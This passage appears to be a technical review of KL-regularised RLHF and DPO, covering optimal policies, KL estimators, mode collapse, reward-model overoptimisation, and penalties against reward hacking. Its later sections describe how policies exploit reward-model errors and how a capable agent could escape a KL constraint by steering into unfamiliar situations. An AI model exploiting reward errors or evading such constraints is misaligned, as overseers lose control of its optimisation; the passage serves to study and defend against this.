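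In one example, the reward is the log of the probability that an answer is inoffensive. With $\beta=1$, the formula multiplies an answer's prior probability by 0.9 if it has a 90% chance of being inoffensive and by 0.1 if it has a 10% chance. The result is the reference policy's distribution conditioned on the answer being inoffensive. With $\beta=0.5$, the multipliers are squared to 0.81 and 0.01, as if two independent readers both had to find the answer inoffensive. This interpretation requires a reward that is never positive, so that $e^{r}$ can be a probability. A developer can meet this condition for any bounded reward by subtracting a constant, which doesn't change the best policy.

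Training is then a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by adjusting a simpler distribution to minimise its KL divergence from the posterior. The rewritten objective above minimises the policy's divergence from the posterior $\pi^*$, whereas the penalty measures the policy's divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

Korbak and colleagues use this to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or shares it among answers that tie for first place. They stress that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this. Even if one story is the best, nobody wants a model that tells only that story. They argue that a full distribution is useful even for tasks such as translation, where a single best answer might seem enough, because it also shows how uncertain the model is. They cite studies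 of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward alone made text less fluent and less varied.

The reference policy acts as a prior, so the optimal policy keeps its relative probabilities for responses with equal reward. Suppose the reference policy calls an unnamed doctor "he" four times as often as "she", and the reward model scores both versions equally. The optimal policy keeps the four-to-one ratio at every value of $\beta$. To even it out, the reward for "she" would have to be higher by $\beta\log 4$, about $1.4\beta$. Dialect, political slant and a habit of long introductions carry over in the same way, as do knowledge and fluency. The objective doesn't distinguish useful habits from harmful ones.

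This reading also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. A developer who never wants swearing could define the target as the reference policy's distribution with all answers containing swear words removed and the rest kept in their original proportions. The developer could then approximate this target by training, or by sampling from the reference policy and discarding unacceptable answers. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on simulating reinforcement learning for black-box agents, gives the same proof for whole episodes.

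The episode version needs care when chance plays a part. Multiplying the probability of a whole episode by $e^{r/\beta}$ also raises the probability of good luck, as if a robot could decide not to slip. In such environments the formula applies to single actions instead. Brown and colleagues give it as

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return, net of later penalties, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, and $V^*(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For text, where the policy chooses every token, the two versions agree.

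Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Their reasons are that reward maximisation degenerates without a penalty, and that generative distributional control, which approximates a target distribution but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, does about as well as RLHF. The algebra can't settle that argument, because it shows only that two descriptions have the same optimum. It also applies only to a perfectly optimised policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses doubt that the formal result still holds when developers limit the distance from the reference policy by stopping early instead of adding a penalty. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little help with choosing $\beta$. It also doesn't explain why average reward during training rises roughly in line with the square root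 of the KL divergence.

### Deriving direct preference optimisation

The formula for the best policy expresses the policy in terms of the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses it in the other direction. With the prompt $x$ restored, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. In the example at $\beta=1$, training raises the probability of C from 0.05 to 0.21, a log ratio of 1.44, and lowers the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.40, a log ratio of −0.56. The log ratios differ by 2, which is the reward gap between C and A.

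Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi$, gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This is the reward model's loss with $\beta$ times the log ratio in place of the reward. Comparisons determine the reward for each prompt only up to a constant, and this loss in effect picks the constant that makes $Z(x)=1$. Each comparison pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The push is strongest when the policy's implied reward is higher for the rejected answer. Its weight is $\beta$ times a factor that is 0.5 at the start, when both implied rewards are 0, and 0.12 once the chosen answer's implied reward is 2 higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could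 degenerate without this weighting.

In a test on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference policy, even when PPO trained on the true reward. On Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. The largest model tested had six billion parameters.

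### When DPO and RLHF agree

DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the network can represent $\pi^*$, and unlimited comparisons cover every answer the policy might give. Real training meets none of these conditions. RLHF samples new answers and scores them with the reward model, while DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the two answers' log ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely and their probability moves to answers that nobody has compared. If a pair is compared only once, the loss also keeps falling as the implied reward gap between its answers grows without limit.

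Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods part for a different reason. Write $\delta_\pi=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$ for how strongly a policy favours the answer people prefer, and $\Delta r$ for that answer's lead in true reward. The closed form gives

$$\delta_{\pi^*}=\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

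If $\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ is at or below $-\Delta r/\beta$, the best policy gives the worse answer at least as often as the better one. This happens with A and C at $\beta=1$, where $\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\Delta r/\beta=-2.64+2=-0.64$. Yang and colleagues state that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this never happens in the dataset.

The "only if" is a stronger claim than their equations support. The step that removes the reward from the Bradley–Terry formula is valid whatever the reference policy prefers. In the example, people choose C over A 88% of the time. With enough comparisons, DPO's loss is lowest when $\beta(\delta_\pi-\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})=2$, so $\delta_\pi$ is again −0.64 and the policy is the same as RLHF's. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also prefers the worse answer in such cases, but call this the optimal trade-off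 between reward and KL divergence.

Their practical warning is better supported. A falling DPO loss shows that the policy favours the preferred answer more than the reference policy did, but the policy may still give the rejected answer more often. The training update also weakens as the policy shifts towards the preferred answer. In the example, its weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.07 by the time C and A are equally likely. Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation, adds a constraint that the preferred answer must be more probable than the rejected one, and they report state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks.

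Whether that constraint is desirable depends on why the preferred answer was less probable. Longer answers are nearly always less probable, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the average token has a probability of one half, 100 extra tokens lower the log-probability by 69. At $\beta=0.1$, a thorough answer 100 tokens longer than a short one would need a reward 6.9 higher, even if the reference policy did not favour bad answers.

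### Estimating the penalty from samples

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over all possible answers, which is infeasible, so training estimates it from answers sampled from the policy. The divergence over whole answers equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Training can therefore apply the penalty token by token, subtracting $\beta$ times the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's probability from the reward for each sampled token.

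Researchers commonly use three estimators of the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy. Let $\rho=\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. Suppose the policy gives answers X and Y half the time each, while the reference policy gives X 80% of the time and Y 20%. The true divergence is then 0.223.

| Estimator | Formula | If the sample is X | If the sample is Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
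| k1 | $\log\rho$ | −0.47 | 0.92 | 0.223 |
| k2 | $\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2$ | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.265 |
| k3 | $\log\rho+1/\rho-1$ | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.223 |

Both k1 and k3 estimate the divergence correctly on average, but k3 is a popular choice for monitoring it because its values vary less and are never negative.

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, which gives the direction in which to change the policy. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that a good estimate of the divergence can have the wrong gradient. Changing the policy alters both each answer's log ratio and how often the policy gives that answer. If a program adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it automatically, it accounts only for the change in the log ratio.

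For k1, the gradient is then zero on average, so the intended penalty only adds noise. For k3, it is the gradient of a different quantity, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. k2 gives the correct gradient, although its value is biased. The older practice of subtracting the log ratio from the reward also works, because the program treats the ratio as a fixed number and reinforces answers according to the resulting reward. Tang and Munos found the faulty version in the published pseudocode for GRPO and in open-source projects such as TRL, a widely used training library.

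The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, averages over the policy's own answers. It is large when the policy gives answers that the reference policy hardly ever gives, but answers that the policy has dropped contribute nothing. Reversing the arguments gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the reference policy's answers. As *TMPO* (2026) sets out for image-generating models, this divergence goes to infinity if the policy drops any of them. Most papers call the first reverse KL and the second forward KL, though Tang and Munos swap the names.

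With $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ as the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three answers at $\beta=1$, $\lambda$ is about 2.11 and the probabilities are 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44, instead of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. A developer who differentiates k3 therefore trains towards a policy that gives C twice as often as intended.

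How much this matters depends on how far the policy moves from the reference policy. When Tang and Munos trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with $\beta=0.001$, the faulty k3 penalty and the correct one gave similar rewards at similar divergences, probably because the two kinds of KL are nearly equal when the policies are close. The faulty k1 penalty did worst. They also trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model by minimising only the divergence. The correct penalty worked, but the faulty k3 penalty made little progress. The difference could also matter in long reinforcement learning runs that move the policy far from the reference policy, but they did not test these.

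Another error in many programs is to penalize each token only for its own log ratio, even though each token also affects which tokens follow and therefore their penalties. Penalizing each token for the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end gives the full gradient, and this reduced the divergence faster in the imitation test.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses such sums to assign credit to tokens. In its tests on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, k1 worked better than k3. Because k3 is never negative, its sums can only penalize departures from the reference policy, whether they are helpful or harmful. Reverse KL also worked better than forward KL, perhaps because forward KL kept the answers more varied than is useful for mathematics. Forward KL may compare better on tasks where variety matters more.

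### Loss of diversity

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents a policy from collapsing onto a few answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that it does, in the sense that the best policy gives every answer some probability if the reference policy does. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite position in its title.

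The closed form supports both, because a probability can be above zero but too small to matter in practice. In the example at $\beta=0.1$, the best policy gives A three times in 100 million. How small the probability gets depends on the reward gaps relative to $\beta$. A learned reward model seldom gives two equally good answers the same score. If their scores differ by 0.1 by accident and $\beta=0.01$, the best policy multiplies the ratio of their probabilities under the reference policy by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. In such cases better optimisation makes the loss of diversity worse, because the optimum itself has almost no variety.

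Verifiable rewards give every correct answer a score of 1, which avoids accidental gaps between correct answers, but the ratio property then applies. If the reference policy solves a problem by one method 99 times as often as by another, so does the best policy. *SAGE* (2026) points out that a rare line of reasoning therefore stays rare even when it earns the reward. Training from samples can make it rarer than the formula implies, because a method that never appears in the samples is never reinforced.

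Raising $\beta$ preserves more variety but lowers reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the reward term and argues that the penalty only counteracts it, and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, so that probabilities end up proportional to rewards. This suits a reward with a natural zero, such as a correctness check. Rewards learned from comparisons have no fixed zero, and adding 10 to every score would change rewards of 0, 1 and 2 into 10, 11 and 12, making very unequal probabilities nearly equal.

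Another common suggestion is to switch to forward KL. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes reverse KL as mode-seeking, meaning that it favours fitting some of the target's high-probability answers well, and forward KL as mass-covering, meaning that it covers the target's answers more broadly but also gives some probability to poor ones. The paper uses a family of divergences between the two. But these divergences are measured from the target $\pi^*$, and the choice affects the result only when the network can't represent $\pi^*$ exactly, since a network that could would reach it with either.

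Reinforcement learning can preserve what a model already knows better than imitating examples does, although imitation minimises a forward KL and so might seem safer. Lambert explains that a pretrained model has many separate clusters of behaviour. Imitation has to cover all the new examples and may take probability from an old cluster to do so, while reinforcement learning can shift a nearby cluster towards higher reward and leave the old one unchanged.

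### Why the penalty speeds up learning

The penalty also reduces how much data a learner needs to come close to the best policy. Suppose a reward model scores C at 2.2 instead of 2. At $\beta=1$, the policy that is best for the wrong scores gives C 25% of the time instead of 21%, and its shortfall on the regularised objective is 0.0036. If the error is half as large, the shortfall is 0.0009, a quarter as much. In general, for small errors,

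$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\approx\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(\hat r-r),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the estimated reward $\hat r$. The error in a fitted reward typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ comparisons, so the shortfall shrinks as $1/n$, as in Han and colleagues' bound for DPO. Without the penalty, a small error can make the policy switch completely from one answer to another, and the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$.

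*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) turns this into a guarantee. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best regularised policy, a learner that collects its data in two stages needs on the order of

$$\max\!\left(\frac{D^2}{\beta^2},\ \frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\right)\log N$$

comparisons, where $D$ measures how well the reference policy covers the answers that matter and $N$ measures how many different reward functions the learner must choose between. Poor coverage raises the first term, but that term doesn't grow as the target accuracy becomes stricter. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve the second term's dependence on $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small.

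The guarantee assumes that rewards stay within a fixed range, that the true reward is among the candidates and that the reference policy has good coverage. The reduction in comparisons also depends on $\beta$. Without a penalty, the usual requirement is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, or 10,000 for $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants. The bound's second term is 1,000 when $\beta=0.1$, but it rises to 100,000 when $\beta=0.001$, the value in Tang and Munos's mathematics test, so the bound offers no advantage at that value.

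*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyzes a learner that improves as it collects data. Regret is the total shortfall over all rounds, $\sum_t \big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\big)$. If the shortfall in round $t$ is $1/t$, the total after a million rounds is about 14. If it is $1/\sqrt t$, the total is about 2,000. The proof works with policies that have exactly the closed form for some estimated reward, but a trained network only approximates that form.

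Both results measure regret on the regularised objective, so a policy with almost no regret can still earn much less reward than the best answer. At $\beta=1$, the best regularised policy in the three-answer example earns an average reward of 0.81, although answer C has a reward of 2. A developer who wants more reward has to lower $\beta$, and the number of comparisons needed then rises again.

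## How far the reference policy protects against errors in the reward

Everything derived from the closed form takes the reward as given. In practice the reward comes from a model with errors, and one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy near answers on which those errors are small. Whether this works depends on how large the reward model's error can be on an answer that the reference policy rarely gives, and on how much the penalty increases if the policy makes that answer common.

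### Overoptimisation curves

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true reward throughout training, which would take an enormous number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a reward model with six billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project, as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the scores from both the smaller model and the six-billion-parameter model.

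They optimised in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the reference policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. They calculated its KL divergence from the reference policy as $\log N-(N-1)/N$, or about 5.9 for N = 1,000. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

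where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back at the reference policy's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve takes about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence to lose all its gains. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

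Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

The KL penalty in effect stopped training early. It made the true reward level off sooner, but at any given divergence the true reward was the same as in a run without the penalty. The penalised runs also had higher reward-model scores at the same divergence, so the gap between the apparent and the true reward was wider. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits the size of each update, which slows the policy's drift even without a penalty.

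KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence from the reference policy than best-of-N sampling did for the same improvement. Some changes to a policy add a lot of divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour.

Random error in the reward model can't by itself explain why the true reward falls. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, both are normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the true reward's variance. Three quarters of any gain in the score is then real, so the true reward keeps rising, though more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to optimisation producing answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may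 keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping. Their experiment doesn't capture mistakes by human judges, which would add to the problem.

### Later measurements

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, but it also overoptimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward and found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Correcting the objective for answer length did not remove the decline.

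Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. If people make $n$ comparisons and the policy's KL divergence is at most $K$, no method can raise the true reward by more than

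$$s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pn)\}} .$$

The first limit arises because picking the best of $m$ random answers gives a KL divergence of about $\log m$ and a gain of about $s\sqrt{2\log m}$. The second arises because $n$ comparisons involve at most $2n$ answers, of which about $2pn$ suit the prompt, and in this model the data give no information about the others. With $p=0.01$, 600 comparisons can support a divergence of about 2.6, and 300,000 about 8.7. Five hundred times as many comparisons therefore raise the maximum gain only from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations.

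To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward that each could reach rose in line with $\sqrt{\log n}$, which explained 95–99% of the variation. The evidence for the square root itself is weaker, because plain $\log n$ explained 99.0% where $\sqrt{\log n}$ explained 99.2%, and it fitted slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels. The researchers reweighted or selected answers from the reference policy and didn't train any policies. Their bound explains why moving further from the reference policy stops helping, but not why the true reward falls. Their proof assumes that the reward model scores each answer at its expected true reward given the data, so extra divergence does no harm. A fitted neural network can give bad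 answers high scores, so extra divergence can lower the true reward.

A similar decline occurred with a simulated robot. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studied a planner that simulates 256 sequences of actions at each step, scores them with a reward model learned from comparisons, and executes the first action of a weighted average. The sequences are random variations on the actions of a policy trained by imitation, which serves as the reference. On a simulated running robot with labels from crowd workers, giving more weight to the highest-scoring sequences cut the true return from 480 to 262. When the planner used the true reward instead, the same change raised the return from 884 to 980.

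In another task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. One of the researchers labelled 300 pairs of clips without knowing their true scores and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they could decide. With these labels, the gentlest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but from a certain search strength upward, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs at every setting. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimise. More labels helped on one task but not on another. With 2,000 simulated labels, hard search improved the drawer result but cut the return for sliding a plate from 977 to 319.

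### A rare answer with an enormous score

A small KL divergence can hide a large change in expected reward. Suppose the reference policy gives a worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores it at 10,000 by mistake while scoring everything else at 0. If training raises that answer's probability to 1% and scales the others down evenly, the divergence is

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.999999}\approx 0.08 .$$

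The expected score rises by about 100, but the true reward doesn't rise. At $\beta=1$ the penalty for this change is 0.08. The optimal policy would go further and give the worthless answer almost every time, because the penalty would still be only $\log 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 13.8. For the penalty to outweigh the gain in score, $\beta$ would have to be above 700, which would also prevent nearly all useful learning.

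Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into a theorem about heavy-tailed rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target average score, however high, and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. Such a policy gives answers with extremely high scores slightly more often than the reference policy does. For example, if scores of a million occur once in a trillion answers, raising their frequency to once in 10,000 adds 100 to the average, but the divergence is only 0.0017. The normalising constant $Z$ in the closed form is infinite for such rewards, so the standard objective has no best policy.

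The learned score is the true reward plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, a policy can have an unlimited expected score and a KL divergence near zero, while its true reward is no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering $\beta$ raises the true reward without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and the researchers think real reward models violate it. For example, an error that grows with answer length isn't independent of quality.

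The theorem shows that harmful policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found score distributions close to normal. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrates. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have increased reward by about 0.02 and KL divergence by 13.35, because Llama, the reference model, gave the sequence a log-probability of about −1,340. These reward models therefore don't seem to have enormous errors that a policy could exploit while staying close to the reference. But results from two models from before 2025 don't establish that later ones are safe, particularly when the reward comes from a source other than a language model's output, such as money earned by an agent.

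### Penalties that charge more for rare answers

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of the two probabilities instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]-1 .$$

The Rényi divergence is a family with an order $\alpha$. It approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1, equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at $\alpha=2$, and at infinite order depends only on the largest ratio. For the one-in-a-million answer, they give:

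| Divergence | Raising the answer to 1% | Always giving the answer |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.08 | 13.8 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| Chi-squared | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The chi-squared divergence suits this problem because it limits how far a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that the reward model's average error on the new policy's answers satisfies

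$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r-r]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{train}}\big[(\hat r-r)^2\big]} .$$

Here $\hat r$ is the learned reward, $r$ is the true reward, and the last factor is the typical size of the error on the reward model's training distribution. Tang and colleagues state this for rewards between 0 and 1, but the algebra works on any scale. In the example, an error of 10,000 on one answer in a million gives a typical error of 10, and the policy that gives this answer 1% of the time has $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\approx 10$. The bound is therefore about 100, almost exactly the true error.

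Tang and colleagues separate this reward-shift error from two others. The first is sampling error, which falls as training uses more prompts and more answers per prompt. More prompts and answers do not reduce the reward-shift error, which needs better preference data or a smaller move from the reference policy. The second error comes from clipping, the common practice of limiting each answer's log ratio to a range such as −5 to 5 to keep the estimated penalty stable. Clipping weakens the penalty where it matters most. If the trained policy gives the one-in-a-million answer a probability of 1%, its log ratio is 9.2, but clipping reduces it to 5.

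Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that overoptimisation on a fixed dataset occurs because algorithms use the data badly, not because the data contain too little information. With the KL penalty, the amount of data needed can depend on how well the data cover every policy that training might consider. With a chi-squared penalty, it depends only on how well they cover the good policy one hopes to match. Pessimistic learners also need only this single-policy coverage. Chi-squared preference optimisation, the method they propose, achieves this by changing one line of DPO. With $\rho=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, DPO uses $\beta\log\rho$ as the implied reward, and the new method, which mixes the two penalties, uses $\beta(\rho+\log\rho)$. To raise an answer's implied reward by $5\beta$, DPO has to make the answer 148 times as likely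 as before, but the new method makes it only 4.5 times as likely, so a few misleading comparisons can do much less damage.

Huang and colleagues assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards lie in a fixed range and that both answers in each comparison come from the reference policy. Their guarantee does not require an explicit estimate of uncertainty, the step that had made earlier pessimistic methods impractical for large models. Under the guarantee, the policy will be competitive with well-covered policies, but it can still exploit errors in the reward. With a plain chi-squared penalty at $\beta=1$, for example, the probability of the worthless answer still rises to about 0.5%, or 5,000 times its original value.

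This protection also discourages useful changes. If training makes each token of a 300-token answer 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes 2.3 million times as likely. A chi-squared penalty on whole answers treats this increase much like the dangerous move in the example, even if every change was an improvement.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study the Rényi divergence as an intermediate option. They assume that the probability of a score above $t$ is at most about $e^{-(t/k)^\theta}$ for some scale $k$, where $\theta=2$ corresponds to a normal distribution and $\theta<1$ to heavy tails. Under this assumption, they prove that the expected reward stays finite for every policy within a fixed Rényi budget, and that the reward from best-of-N sampling grows no faster than $(\log N)^{1/\theta}$. From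 N = 10 to N = 1,000, this bound grows by a factor of 1.7 for $\theta=2$ and 9 for $\theta=\tfrac12$. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences designed to fool the reward model, higher Rényi orders kept the learned and true rewards closer together than KL did.

The assumption rules out tails that shrink only as a power of $t$, which are common in finance and the most dangerous kind. The protection also depends on using a budget for the divergence, as Zhang and colleagues do in their guarantee. With an order-2 Rényi budget of 0.08, the probability of the worthless answer can rise only to about 0.03%, and the expected score rises by 3 instead of 100. But if a developer instead subtracts the divergence from the reward at $\beta=1$, the penalty for always giving the worthless answer is 13.8, the same as with KL, while the gain in reward is 10,000.

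### Rewards that correlate with the true reward

A bound on the reward model's error doesn't show whether optimising the model will increase the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) addresses this with a definition of reward hacking, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) adopts and extends. The definition assumes that the learned reward, or proxy, has some positive correlation $c$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising this proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy.

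Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let $g$ be the new policy's average proxy reward. Liu and colleagues prove that the true reward improves by at least

$$c\,g-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2} ,$$

where $\chi^2$ compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. The true reward consists of a part that follows the proxy, with weight $c$, and an unrelated remainder, with weight $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. The first term is the sure gain on the part that follows the proxy. The second is the most that the remainder could fall, given how far the policy has moved.

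With a correlation of $c=0.8$ and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, a policy with $\chi^2=1.5$ improves the true reward by at least 0.38. With $\chi^2=5$ the bound is −0.4, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward. Liu and colleagues instead maximise the bound, which is the same as training against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. They report better worst-case reward than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all five of their environments.

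The penalty has to apply to the states an agent visits, because a small change in its actions can greatly change where it spends its time. Suppose a robot's episode lasts 1,000 steps. At the first step, the reference policy leaves a mapped area with probability 0.1% and never returns if it does. A new policy leaves with probability 50% and otherwise behaves identically. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions averages only 0.003 per step over the episode. But the expected share of time spent outside the map rises from 0.1% to 50%, and the chi-squared divergence over states is about 249. When a model writes text, the state is everything written so far, so a penalty on whole answers already takes the states into account.

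The guarantee requires a value for the correlation $c$, which is hard to estimate when errors are rare. If the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, the error on the one-in-a-million answer reduces the correlation to about 0.1. A developer who checked 10,000 answers from the reference policy would have a 99% chance of missing that answer and measuring a perfect correlation. The bound also gives no protection in states that the reference policy never visits.

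### When the reference policy is an imitation

Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that a KL penalty becomes unreliable for advanced agents even when no action receives an enormous score. If a trusted person would never take some harmful action, any agent that might take it would have an infinite KL divergence from that person's policy, so a KL penalty would prevent the action. But developers have only a model that predicts what people do, and a good predictor is uncertain, especially in situations unlike any in its data.

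Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised Bayesian predictor, which weights many hypotheses about how the person behaves. If it gives weight $w$ to the hypothesis that the person follows some policy $\nu$, the probability it assigns to any course of events is at least $w$ times the probability under $\nu$. The divergence of $\nu$ from the predictor is therefore at most $\log(1/w)$. If $w$ is one in a million, this bound is 13.8 for the whole episode, however long it lasts. Only the first few unusual actions add much to the divergence, because the predictor then assigns a higher probability to more of them. A capable agent could bring about a new situation, in which the data are no longer evidence against strange behaviour, and then do something simple that scores well. Such a predictor gives simpler behaviour more weight in advance, which lowers the bound.

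"RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" suggests a stricter rule, "don't do anything I *mightn't* do", which would rule out any action that, as far as the program can tell, the person might never take. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper acknowledges that current systems are too weak to show exactly the failure it describes.

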